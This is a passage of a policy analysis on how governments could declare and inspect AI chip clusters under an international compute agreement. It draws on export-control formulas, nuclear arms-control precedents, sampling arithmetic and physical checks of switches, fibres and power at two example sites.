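Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, which gives 6 × 10²² FLOP for INTELLECT-1 and about 4.8 × 10²³ for Covenant-72B. Scher and colleagues would require a state to report both runs in advance, since they exceed 10²² FLOP, and the larger is about half the size they would prohibit. Training over slow links is already a way to break an agreement with limits that low.

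The case is weaker for limits around 10²⁶ FLOP, because that is 200 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B, and nobody has published a slow-link run close to it. Still, simple arithmetic gives little reason to expect bandwidth to be the obstacle. A trillion parameters in 32-bit numbers take up 4,000 gigabytes, and compressing them 150-fold leaves 27 gigabytes. Sending that once an hour requires about 60 megabits a second, the speed of a home internet connection. Whether a model of that size would still learn well with such rough and infrequent updates is an open question. The answer would also depend on the number of copies, and the results from Charles and colleagues suggest that a few large sites would have an easier time than hundreds of small ones.

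Scher and Thiergart had anticipated the problem in 2024 and thought that inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

A connection test can still show that chips belong together, because fast links are strong evidence that the owner could use them on one run, but the absence of fast links is now only weak evidence that chips are separate. The safest rule bases the duty to declare on the total capacity of a site or owner and uses the connection lines only to describe what the declared chips can do. An error in those lines would then lead another government to misjudge how efficiently a run would go, but it would not remove any chips from the register.

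### The old discount for weak links

Those lines could also feed a graded measure, in which weakly linked chips count for less instead of not counting at all. US export controls had such a measure for computers until 2006. It was called composite theoretical performance (CTP), and its unit was a million theoretical operations a second. The formula was:

CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + C₃ × TP₃ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ

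TP is the theoretical performance of each processor, starting with the fastest, which counted in full. C is the share that each further processor contributed. If the processors shared memory, C was normally 0.75. If only data channels connected them, C depended on two things:

- The processor's place in the sequence gave a base figure of 0.75 up to the 32nd processor, 0.60 up to the 64th, 0.45 up to the 256th and 0.30 beyond that.
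- The exporter multiplied this figure by the combined speed of the processor's channels divided by 20 megabytes a second, with a maximum of 1.

A machine with 64 processors rated at 1,000 each scored 43,450 with channels of 20 megabytes a second, but only about 11,600 with channels of 5 megabytes a second, because every processor after the first then counted for a quarter as much.

The idea is attractive for AI chips, but its numbers are out of date. An Ironwood chip's slow connection carries 12,500 megabytes a second, 625 times the reference speed, so the formula would no longer apply any discount for a weak link. The remaining discount, for large numbers of processors, would reduce Site G from 9,216 chips to the equivalent of 2,818. If the same pod ran as 28 slices, each would score 149 and together they would score about 4,170, almost 50 per cent more than the undivided pod. If the authorities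 accepted that the chips in a pod share memory, the whole pod would score 6,912. There is a real argument that they do, because TPU chips can write to one another's memory, although they cannot read it.

Critics had attacked the measure well before its end. In December 2000 the US General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that the system for controlling high-performance computers was ineffective and the measure outdated. It also said that controls on individual machines could not stop a country from linking many uncontrolled ones. A threshold on each slice has the same weakness today.

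In December 2005 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls among several dozen countries, agreed to replace CTP. BIS (2006) carried out the agreement in a rule of 24 April 2006. The new measure, adjusted peak performance, adds up the processors' peak rates on 64-bit numbers, with a weight of 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and 0.3 for others. It has no sliding scale for links and counts only processors that share memory, leaving out those connected only through a local network. The formula is simpler than CTP's, but *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (BIS, 2006) still takes 32 pages to explain it.

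A modern version would need a much higher reference speed. If it were 100 gigabytes a second per chip, connecting a second Ironwood pod to the first would add only an eighth of the second pod's capacity, because each chip has 12.5 gigabytes a second between pods. Two pods would then score 383 million TPP instead of 680 million. This 87.5 per cent discount is far larger than the losses in the slow-link experiments, so the score would leave out most of the second pod's real value. A reference speed based on DiLoCo would be so low that almost every connected chip would count in full. The parties would have to keep renegotiating the discount as training methods improved.

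The discount works better as an analyst's tool than as a treaty term. A government that has another state's chip list and link speeds can apply the discount it thinks is right, and revise it after new experiments, without anyone amending the treaty.

### How arms control counted warheads

Nuclear arms control had to account for missiles that could carry more warheads than were loaded. The 1991 START I treaty attributed a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile. An American Minuteman III counted as three warheads, however many it carried. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, counted the warheads actually loaded on each deployed missile. The United States later loaded a single warhead on each Minuteman III, so each counted as one.

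Attributed warheads are like a cluster's attainable size, and loaded warheads are like its configured size. Counting loaded warheads worked for New START because loading them is slow. Crews have to open a silo, bring warheads from storage and fit them, one missile at a time. The treaty allowed up to ten inspections a year at bases with deployed missiles, where the host declared the number of warheads on each missile and the inspectors picked one missile to check. A state that wanted to reload hundreds of missiles would have needed many months and could have expected the other side to notice by satellite. Google's switches, however, change a pod's configuration thousands of times a day, and satellite images show only the building's roof.

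Critics of New START made the corresponding complaint anyway. They called the difference between the number of warheads loaded on missiles and the number that could be loaded "upload capacity", and warned that either side could use it after leaving the treaty. The treaty expired in February 2026, and the missiles still have room for more warheads.

START I let a party attribute fewer warheads to some missiles, within limits. To cut the attributed number by more than two per missile, it had to destroy the platform that held the warheads and install a smaller one. An optical network operator that wants to declare a cluster smaller than the attainable size should likewise have to remove switches or fibre, not just promise to leave them unused.

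Even physical changes can lead to disputes. Under New START, the United States converted 56 launch tubes on its Trident submarines and 41 B-52H bombers so that they no longer counted toward the treaty's limits. Russia objected for years that it could not confirm the conversions were irreversible. A treaty on AI hardware should specify in advance what counts as removing a connection, for example that the operator must take the fibres out of the hall, not just unplug them.

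### Which changes need notice

Attainable size changes only when equipment does, so an operator needs to give notice only of physical changes. Similarly, the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement requires a state to supply design information about its nuclear plants and to report relevant modifications early enough for inspectors to adjust their methods.

The duty can cover connections as well as machines. In January 2023, IAEA inspectors on an unannounced visit to Iran's Fordow plant found that Iran had changed the pipework between two cascades, which are groups of centrifuges that enrich uranium together. The agency had records of all the centrifuges, but the new connections differed substantially from the arrangement Iran had declared, and Iran had not given notice of the change. The agency had designed its monitoring around the declared arrangement. Declaring a TPU pod's attainable size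 avoids this problem because the declaration already includes every arrangement the switches can produce.

A rule could separate fixed connections from reconfigurable ones where Google's own records do. Zu and colleagues describe a database that lists the racks, switches and hosts in a data centre and the cables from each cube to the optical switches. Google models connections within a cube as fixed, and its software links cubes into larger groups when a job needs them. Changes to the fixed part of such a database are the ones that matter to other governments.

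| Change | Notice | Effect on the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| New racks with AI chips | 14 days before connection | Adds chips and may raise attainable size |
| More switches, or switches with more ports, on the fast network | 14 days before installation | May raise attainable size |
| New fibre between halls, or equipment that puts existing fibre into use | 14 days before use | May combine two sites into one |
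| Faster network cards or ports | 14 days before use | Raises the speed of the links |
| Removing switches or fibre to claim a lower number | Before the work, so that inspectors can attend | Lowers attainable size |
| Replacing a failed part with the same model | Next quarterly register | Changes serial numbers only |
| Making, reshaping or ending slices | None | None |
| Swapping a faulty cube for an installed spare | None | None |
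| Moving a job or changing a customer | None | None |

The 14-day period comes from Scher and colleagues, who propose it for moving chips. Their draft also requires approval for those moves, but notice alone would probably be enough for changes to the network, because refusing permission for a switch would involve foreign officials in the design of a data centre.

The notice about switches is the most valuable because it would come first. Zu and colleagues report that Google installs the optical switches of a TPU v4 pod before the cubes. Other governments would therefore learn from a notice of 48 planned switches with 128 ports each that the hall can hold a 4,096-chip machine, weeks or months before the last racks are delivered. The operator could then give one notice for all the racks of a pod, with a planned number and a completion date, instead of 64 notices.

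Requiring notice for slices would produce thousands of reports a day from each pod, which would bury this information and reveal much of Google's business. By comparison, the United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 notifications in New START's first twelve years, or about six a day for two nuclear arsenals.

US export law now takes the opposite approach for restricted customers and requires operators to keep watching for changes of use, as The Legal 500 explains. That makes sense for a rule about who uses the chips. A treaty that needed the same information about training runs would do better to ask for it in separate reports on large runs, to keep the hardware register short enough to read.

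### What operators will object to

Google could argue that attainable size overstates the cluster size used in practice. Customers can rent standard Ironwood slices of up to 2,048 chips, and a pod that always ran four of these would still appear in the register as 9,216. The objection is correct about use, but how much it matters depends on what the treaty attaches to the number. If the number is only recorded, the operator loses little, because the register entry gives the total number of chips anyway. If it triggers inspections or restrictions, the parties could base those on the site's total TPP instead, which is 340 million whatever the slice size. They could also let operators add a note listing their usual slice sizes, which other governments could take into account or ignore.

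A cloud company that uses most of its AI chips to answer customers' questions could also ask why those chips belong on a list meant for training. The US rule exempts computing that serves only commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products in online shops, provided the supplier reports the customer and the amount of TPP. Katten points out that any system that generates new text, images or software does not qualify, and that the rule's introduction seems to contradict the exemption by requiring a licence after 90 days. Such an exemption depends on what the chips are doing at the time, which a hardware inspector cannot see.

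Bandwidth offers a firmer basis for an exemption. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips with fast links inside the group and very slow links to everything else. The slow links would be fast enough for the text that a model reads and writes but too slow for training updates. Text needs little bandwidth. Zuo and colleagues reported that an H100 processes about 6,300 input tokens a second, so 128 of them process about 800,000. At four bytes a token, that is roughly 26 megabits a second.

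The exemption would need a limit close to that figure. At 25 gigabits a second, the group could send a thousand times more data than it needs for text. Even at 100 megabits a second, it could send 45 gigabytes an hour, more than the 27 gigabytes estimated for a compressed trillion-parameter update. Video models need much more capacity than text models, so many products would exceed the limit. Some operators might accept such a limit on part of their hardware in return for lighter inspections, if tamper-resistant equipment enforced it. They should still list those chips, because someone could later remove the limit.

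The most serious objection is that the rule penalises good engineering. Google installed optical switches so that a job could avoid broken machines, but those switches raise the declared number under attainable size. An operator that wanted a low number could replace them with fixed fibres that join the cubes in groups of five. If each host is available 99 per cent of the time, all 80 hosts in a group would be available at once only about 45 per cent of the time. With switches, the operator can build a slice from any five healthy cubes. Pushing operators towards fixed wiring would waste chips and electricity without reducing anyone's risk.

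Basing the duties on the site's total removes most of that pressure, since an operator gains nothing from fixed wiring if its obligations stay the same. The parties can also treat spares more generously than START I treated missiles. Site G's pod has 16 more cubes than a machine of 8,192 chips would need, and its entry could mark 1,024 chips as reserves as long as they remain on the list. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* argues that any mechanism for checking clusters has to adapt to many chip designs and network layouts. The wording of the rule has to adapt too. Huawei's UB-Mesh has a spare chip in every rack and Google has spare cubes in the hall, so a clause that mentioned only one of these arrangements would favour the company that used it.

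## Checking a declaration on site and from records

A declaration for Site G would list 9,216 Ironwood chips at one address and state that one fast network can join all of them. It would be false if some of those chips were elsewhere, if the hall held undeclared chips, or if the network could join more chips than declared. Inspectors can test for all of this with seven checks, which they should do roughly in the order below because the paper records show what to look for in the hall. The checks do not cover whether the chips are training a prohibited model.

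If both declarations are true, inspectors should find the following.

| What inspectors should find | Site G | Site H |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 9,216 | 9,216 |
| Racks with AI chips | 144 | 288 |
| Hosts or servers | 2,304 | 1,152 |
| Fast links that run to switches outside the rack or server | 13,824 | 129,024 |
| Most chips on one fast network | 9,216 | 384 |
| Power at full load | About 10 megawatts | About 13 megawatts |

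Google says a full Ironwood pod draws nearly 10 megawatts. Site H's power figure is 24 times the 559 kilowatts that SemiAnalysis estimates for a CloudMatrix 384.

### Step 1: match the chips with production records

Inspectors compare the declared serial numbers with the records of the firms that made, packaged, tested and shipped the chips. The number of chips that left the packaging plant, minus those sold to others, destroyed or in storage, should equal the number on the owner's list. A shortfall on the list can reveal chips that went to an undeclared hall, which inspectors would not find by visiting Site G.

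The best place to count chips is at packaging, where dies and memory become one part, because the declaration also counts packages. TSMC dominates advanced packaging for AI chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative at a comparable scale. Every chip of a given model uses the same amount of fast memory, so deliveries from the three memory makers give a second count.

Suppose the plant shipped 10,000 Ironwood chips, and Google declared 9,216 at Site G and 300 in its repair stock. That leaves 484 chips undeclared, or about 1,130 H100-equivalents. Google might say that they had failed, which would be hard to disprove unless inspectors had watched them being destroyed.

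The weakness of this step is its reliance on documents. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), a study of US export enforcement, describes tracing a random sample of chips through contracts, shipping papers and warehouse receipts. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as low, because companies can forge papers and hide behind obscure ownership, and they expect it to work only against evaders of low to moderate sophistication. A government that had decided to break a treaty would be far more capable than those evaders.

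Google and Huawei probably keep better records than a reseller would, but the company that ordered the chips is also the one whose declaration is being checked. Many of the records for Ascend chips would come from factories in China, so the United States would be checking a Chinese declaration against Chinese records. China would have similar doubts about records from Google and its suppliers.

Chips made before the agreement are even harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten split the 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI could not trace to a company into 1.12 million attributed to China and 3.36 million with other owners, some of them small known companies and some unknown. They expect further work to trace many of these and leave about a million unexplained, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. That is more than a hundred times the number of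 chips at Site G.

### Step 2: sample racks and serial numbers

Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a share p of the declaration's entries is false, the chance that n random checks miss all the false entries is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 5 per cent false entries and 59 checks, that is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.9 per cent, so the inspectors find at least one false entry with 95 per cent probability. The number of checks needed hardly changes with the size of the site, so 59 would be enough for 9,000 chips or 900,000.

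Inspectors need fewer checks when there are few items to choose from and they never check the same one twice. If the false entries fill whole racks, about 7 of Site G's 144 racks are false, and inspectors need to open 50. At Site H, where 14 of the 288 racks would be false, they need to open 55.

Smaller lies take much more work, as these figures for Site G show.

| False entries | Chips missing | H100-equivalents missing | Random checks for a 95 per cent chance |
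|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 922 | 2,150 | 29 |
| 5 per cent | 461 | 1,070 | 59 |
| 1 per cent | 92 | 214 | 294 |
| 0.1 per cent | 9 | 21 | About 2,600 |

Nine missing Ironwoods would still exceed the 16 H100-equivalent threshold for the register proposed by Scher and colleagues, and inspectors would have to check more than a quarter of the hall to find the gap. Repeated visits help if the declaration stays false. If 1 per cent of the chips are misdeclared, inspectors who check 59 chips per visit have a 45 per cent chance of finding the discrepancy on one visit and about a 91 per cent chance over four.

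Inspectors have to pick chips from the list and look for them in the hall, which reveals missing chips, and also pick racks in the hall and look up their chips in the list, which reveals chips that the owner left out. They should draw the sample after the host has handed over the list, and the parties should ban equipment moves during the visit so that nobody can bring in boards from another site.

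A matching serial number does not prove that the chip is real. A press release from the US Department of Justice, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes an alleged scheme in which a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers, many of which went on to China. The defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025, and reused some of them for an inspection by the US Commerce Department. Surveillance cameras recorded two people using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. No court has ruled on these allegations, but if they are true, checking 59 stickers could have found nothing wrong.

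Avellar and Grunewald conclude from the case that inspectors should check the identity of their guides, since one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Inspectors should also look for signs that someone has moved a label, and test whether the equipment works. The stronger check is attestation, in which a powered-on chip proves its identity with a secret key stored inside it. A hall in operation is also harder to fake than a warehouse of boxes, because inspectors can pick chips and ask the host to run a short program on them.

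Avellar and Grunewald also propose asking owners to send in randomly chosen chips within 24 to 48 hours. They cite a US supercomputing centre that already replaced about 0.45 per cent of its 1,056 Nvidia chips a year, so a few more removals would add little work. At Site G, a request for one chip would probably mean removing a liquid-cooled board that holds four, but Google could switch in a spare cube in the meantime. To tell real chips from copies, inspectors would need a reference chip of each model, taken from the factory under supervision.

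On-site inspection is the most mature of the seven checks. Avellar and Grunewald call it established and highly effective, though costly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it "currently deployable" but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous.

Cameras can cover part of the time between visits. Avellar and Grunewald would place each camera in view of another, so that anyone who tampered with one would appear on the other. They worry that an operator could replace the live feed with a synthetic one, and suggest adding laser scanners, which nuclear inspectors combine with cameras to detect movement around guarded items.

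### Step 3: count switches, ports and fibres

The number of chips in a hall does not determine how many of them the fast network can join. For that, inspectors count the places where a fibre can be plugged in. The TPU v4 pod, where each cube takes up 96 ports, shows that the two counts agree. Jouppi and Swing give 6,144 fibre strands for the whole pod, and its 48 switches have 6,144 working ports. The limit follows from the ports alone:

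largest number of cubes = total switch ports ÷ 96

The port count is more useful at Site G, because Google has not published the number of ports on Ironwood's switches. The site's 144 cubes need 13,824 ports. If inspectors found 15,360, the switches could serve 160 cubes, and the inspectors would look for another 16 racks in the hall or in storage.

The limit holds only at a given speed. In principle, an operator could plug in only half of each cube's fibres and use the same ports to connect twice as many cubes, halving the bandwidth between cubes. That would mean replugging thousands of fibres, which inspectors could see, but the possibility is a good reason for the entry to record both the size of the network and the speed per chip.

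The same count is less ambiguous at Site H. Inspectors should find 5,376 ports in each supernode's switch racks and the same number of links from its servers. If no port is free, the supernode can connect at most 384 chips.

Switch racks can also indicate plans to add chips. For example, a hall with all 32 communication racks of an Atlas 950 but only 16 of its 128 chip racks would hold 1,024 chips on a network built for 8,192.

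One person counting Site G's 13,824 fibres at ten seconds each would need 38 hours, so inspectors would count ports on the front of the switches and check only a sample of fibres. If they counted only the declared switches, they would miss an undeclared one in another room. They should therefore start at the racks, where fibres have to leave the cube, and follow them outwards.

### Step 4: compare the wiring with the declared design

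For Site G, the declared design can be a list with one line per fibre, giving the rack, the position on the rack, the switch and the port. Inspectors draw lines at random and trace each fibre from end to end. The sampling arithmetic is the same as for chips, so 59 fibres are enough to detect a list in which 5 per cent of the lines are wrong. Telecoms technicians routinely measure a fibre's length by sending a pulse of light down it and timing the reflection. If a fibre should run 40 metres to a switch but measures two kilometres, it leaves the building.

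The wiring pattern provides a second test. If Ironwood keeps TPU v4's design, each cube has two fibres on each of 48 switches, one from each end of a row of chips. A rack that doesn't match this pattern is either badly installed or connected to something else.

At Site H, an inspector can choose one switch chip and follow its 48 ports, which should lead to 48 different servers in the same supernode. Every port is in use, so a fast link to a neighbouring supernode would have to replace a declared one.

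A comparison like this exposed the changed pipework at Fordow, where inspectors could check what they saw against a declared arrangement. But it shows only how the data hall looked that day, and technicians can replug fibres after the inspectors leave. Tamper-evident seals on the cable panels would show whether anyone had. Ordinary repairs would break some seals, so the operator would have to log each repair, and inspectors would have to decide which broken seals to investigate.

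### Step 5: read the records of switch settings

Google's software logs which cubes the switches have joined, and an operator could give inspectors that log. The log is weak evidence of how the chips were connected, because the company that runs the switches also wrote the program that produces it and could edit or omit entries. Inspectors would find nothing in the hall that would reveal this, because reconfiguring the machine doesn't move any cables (Jouppi and Swing's slide reads "No rewiring; just reload routing table").

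An optical switch cannot supply an independent record either. It redirects light without reading the data, so it doesn't record how much data passed between two cubes, or whether any did. Huawei's electronic switches do process the data and could count it at each port, but the counts would come from Huawei's firmware.

Management software for Nvidia clusters also shows operators their network in detail. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* doubts that governments could rely on such software without giving operators easy ways to tamper with it. Individual switches and network cards are no substitute, because each has information only about the devices directly connected to it, and only the operator's central software covers the whole network.

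The logs are still useful for finding contradictions. A log that refers to 150 cubes in a hall with 144 declared racks needs explaining, and so does a 4,096-chip job on a day when the power meter showed the hall nearly idle.

Operators can also make later editing of their logs detectable. Scher and Thiergart describe hashing, which turns a file into a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If Google deposited the code for each day's log with the inspectorate, an inspector could request any day's log months later and check that nobody had rewritten it. The code would not reveal a log that was false from the start. Because the declaration records attainable size, inspectors can confirm it without logs, but they can use the logs to choose which racks to open.

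### Step 6: monitor the links that cross the boundary

Inspectors next count the fibres that leave the building and note the highest speed of the equipment at their ends. Site G's chips can together send 115,200 gigabytes a second onto the data-centre network, but those fibres may carry much less. With 100 outgoing links of 800 gigabits a second each, they could carry at most 10,000 gigabytes a second, and sending a trillion-parameter model's corrections to another site would take about a fifth of a second under ideal conditions.

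A meter on each outgoing link can then record how much data passes without reading it, and checking a declaration needs only these totals. If two halls that their owner declared as separate sites regularly exchange thousands of gigabytes a second, the parties have good reason to ask whether the halls belong in one entry. The network taps that Baker and colleagues describe would go further by analysing data passing between chips to check whether it matched the declared work.

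However, low traffic does not show that two sites are working separately. By the earlier estimate, sending one compressed update an hour for a trillion-parameter model takes about 60 megabits a second, less than a millionth of the capacity of those 100 links. No meter could pick that out from ordinary traffic. Scher and colleagues expect measurements of power, heat and bandwidth taken outside a data centre to give only "some clues" about what happens inside.

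Data can also leave by routes that are not metered. Scher and Thiergart note that 500 megabits a second, about what a 5G phone can reach, could be enough for a group of chips to join a distributed training run, and they suggest metal enclosures that block radio signals. An employee could also carry out a 27-gigabyte compressed update on a memory stick.

### Step 7: cross-check power draw and satellite images

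Satellite images and electricity records can point to sites missing from the list, while the other checks mostly concern sites on it. Avellar and Grunewald recall that the IAEA's early safeguards relied on inspecting facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. The agency later began to assess all the information it had about a state.

Satellites become unreliable for finding data centres below about 10 megawatts, roughly the power of one Ironwood pod. Koopmanschap and Barten base this limit on a published classifier for satellite images, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, the largest of which drew 3.2 megawatts. The main clue is cooling, because a 10-megawatt facility fits on about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers, and only 3 per cent of small and medium-sized US commercial buildings have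 a cooling tower. Koopmanschap and Barten note that their limit rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

The limit in megawatts also corresponds to different amounts of compute for different chips, so satellites are most likely to miss the most efficient hardware. An Ironwood pod provides about 21,500 H100-equivalents with the power that 10,000 H100s need. A TPU site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need less than 5 megawatts and could fall below the limit. Site H, with 7,300 H100-equivalents, draws over 13 megawatts and would be easier to find.

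Electricity records have a similar problem. A utility can see a steady load of 10 megawatts, but smelters, paper mills and chip factories also draw steady power. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out undetected facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owners are trying to hide them.

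At a declared site, inspectors can compare metered power with the chip list. Site G draws about 1.1 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and all other equipment. An unexplained extra megawatt could power about 920 more Ironwoods, or 2,150 H100-equivalents. Smaller additions would be indistinguishable from normal variation between jobs, and undeclared chips that are switched off would not show up on the meter.

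### Limits built into the hardware

Some researchers propose building limits into the hardware so that a chip cannot connect to more than a certain number of others, which would make part of this checking unnecessary. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes two such designs.

One design is a fixed group, a predefined pod of chips with fast links only to each other. The chips test themselves and stop working if they find altered firmware or an extra chip.

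The other is an adjustable cap. Each chip has a secret identity, checks the identity of any chip that tries to connect, and refuses new connections once it has reached its limit. Only an authority such as a regulator can raise the limit. Encrypting all traffic between chips could enforce the cap, since a chip without the right key could not use the data.

Neither design is ready. The H100 can encrypt its connection to the server's CPUs, but its NVLink ports would probably need new hardware. It is unclear whether operators could securely replace a broken chip in a fixed group, which matters in a hall where hosts fail every day. An attacker who compromised a few devices could also use them to connect groups that are supposed to be separate.

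The 128-chip groups that Scher and Thiergart propose would need no new chips. A physical switch in the network equipment would let each group communicate at either normal speed, about 400 gigabits a second, or 1 megabit a second. Cameras and inspectors could see which setting was in use.

The lower figure is based on Llama 3.1, a 405-billion-parameter model from Meta. Conventional training would need about 131 gigabytes a second in each direction for each group, whereas text needs only about 85 kilobytes a second. The calculation assumes that slow-link methods could cut the training figure 10,000-fold, to 13.1 megabytes a second. At 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) a second, such a run would still take about a hundred times as long.

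Loading the model into memory would also take 75 days at that speed, so Scher and Thiergart would allow fast connections, perhaps once every 48 hours. Groups could use those connections to pool their corrections. At Llama's pace of 6.2 seconds a step, that would be once every 28,000 steps, compared with every 100 to 500 in the experiments they cite. It is unknown whether training would work with such rare exchanges. In 2024 they judged the equipment highly feasible within two years, but they stressed that their numbers were only an illustration.

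Google's hardware is already close to a fixed group. An Ironwood rack with no optical fibres attached is a group of 64 chips connected by copper wires, and an inspector can see that no fibres are attached. The operator would still have to slow the rack's connection to the data-centre network. A CloudMatrix 384 is harder to divide because all its servers share the same switches. Limiting it to groups of 128 chips would require removing switches and links or trusting Huawei's settings.

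Every limit that depends on firmware has the same weak point, which is that it requires trusting the chip's maker. Google and Huawei could each keep a copy of the secret keys in their chips, so a chip's report that it is in a group of 128 is only what its maker programmed it to report. Attestation in step 2 also has this weakness. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe problems with on-chip security features.

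Baker and colleagues suggest partial remedies. Revoking the maker's keys may allow the verifier to take over the authority to approve firmware. Inspectors could also scan a finished chip and compare its layout with the published design, but Baker and colleagues list that among the technical problems still to be solved. Until then, checking these two companies' declarations depends mostly on physical inspection, because a port count does not depend on who wrote the firmware.

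### What the operator can keep secret

The physical checks expose less confidential information than the other checks. If inspectors can count ports, they can prove a network's maximum size without reading Google's control software. At each step, the operator can hide most of what it would want to protect.

| Step | Inspectors need to see | The operator can mask |
|---|---|---|
| Production records | Serial numbers, models, shipping and scrap records | Prices and contract terms |
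| Sampling | Labels on the chosen chips, and proof that they run | Other boards, customers' names and data |
| Ports and fibres | Number of switches, ports and fibres, and their top speed | Mirror design and control software |
| Wiring | Both ends of the chosen links | The rest of the wiring list |
| Switch records | Rack numbers, times and group sizes on the chosen days | Job names and customers |
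| Boundary | Number and speed of outgoing links, total traffic | The data itself |
| Power | Total for the site | Readings for each rack or job |

Baker and colleagues consider declarations of who owns which chips less sensitive than declarations of what the chips do, which would contain model weights and training code. Cryptography can still limit what inspectors learn from the ownership and wiring lists. In an escrow scheme like the one Scher and Thiergart describe, the operator would hand over its whole wiring list with each line encrypted separately, then unlock only the 59 lines that the inspectors choose. It could not later change the lines that stay locked. The comparison with production records needs every serial number, but it could run on a computer that both sides have secured and that outputs only the numbers that fail to match. Baker and colleagues propose such machines for much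 more sensitive material, so checking serial numbers would be a modest first test of them.

The inspectors' own equipment is a risk to the host. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to upload photographs stamped with the time and place to a government database. That suits a US agency checking American exports, but neither Google nor Huawei would let a rival government photograph its racks freely. Under New START, the host could cover the warheads on a missile, and the inspectors counted the covered objects. A host could similarly cover everything on a circuit board except the chip labels, and both governments could examine the cameras and meters before use. Shih and colleagues discuss how the United States and China could do verification research that both would trust, and expect acceptable arrangements to need input from public authorities and industry.

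The right to mask equipment should not become a right to refuse access to a rack. Suppose 7 of Site G's racks are false and the inspectors choose 50 at random. The sample will contain two or three of the false racks on average. If the host may keep five racks closed for commercial secrecy, it can almost always hide every false rack in the sample. A host that cannot open a chosen rack should have to prove what the rack contains another way, such as by sending one of the rack's boards to a neutral laboratory, and the inspectors should record the rack as unverified until the host does so.
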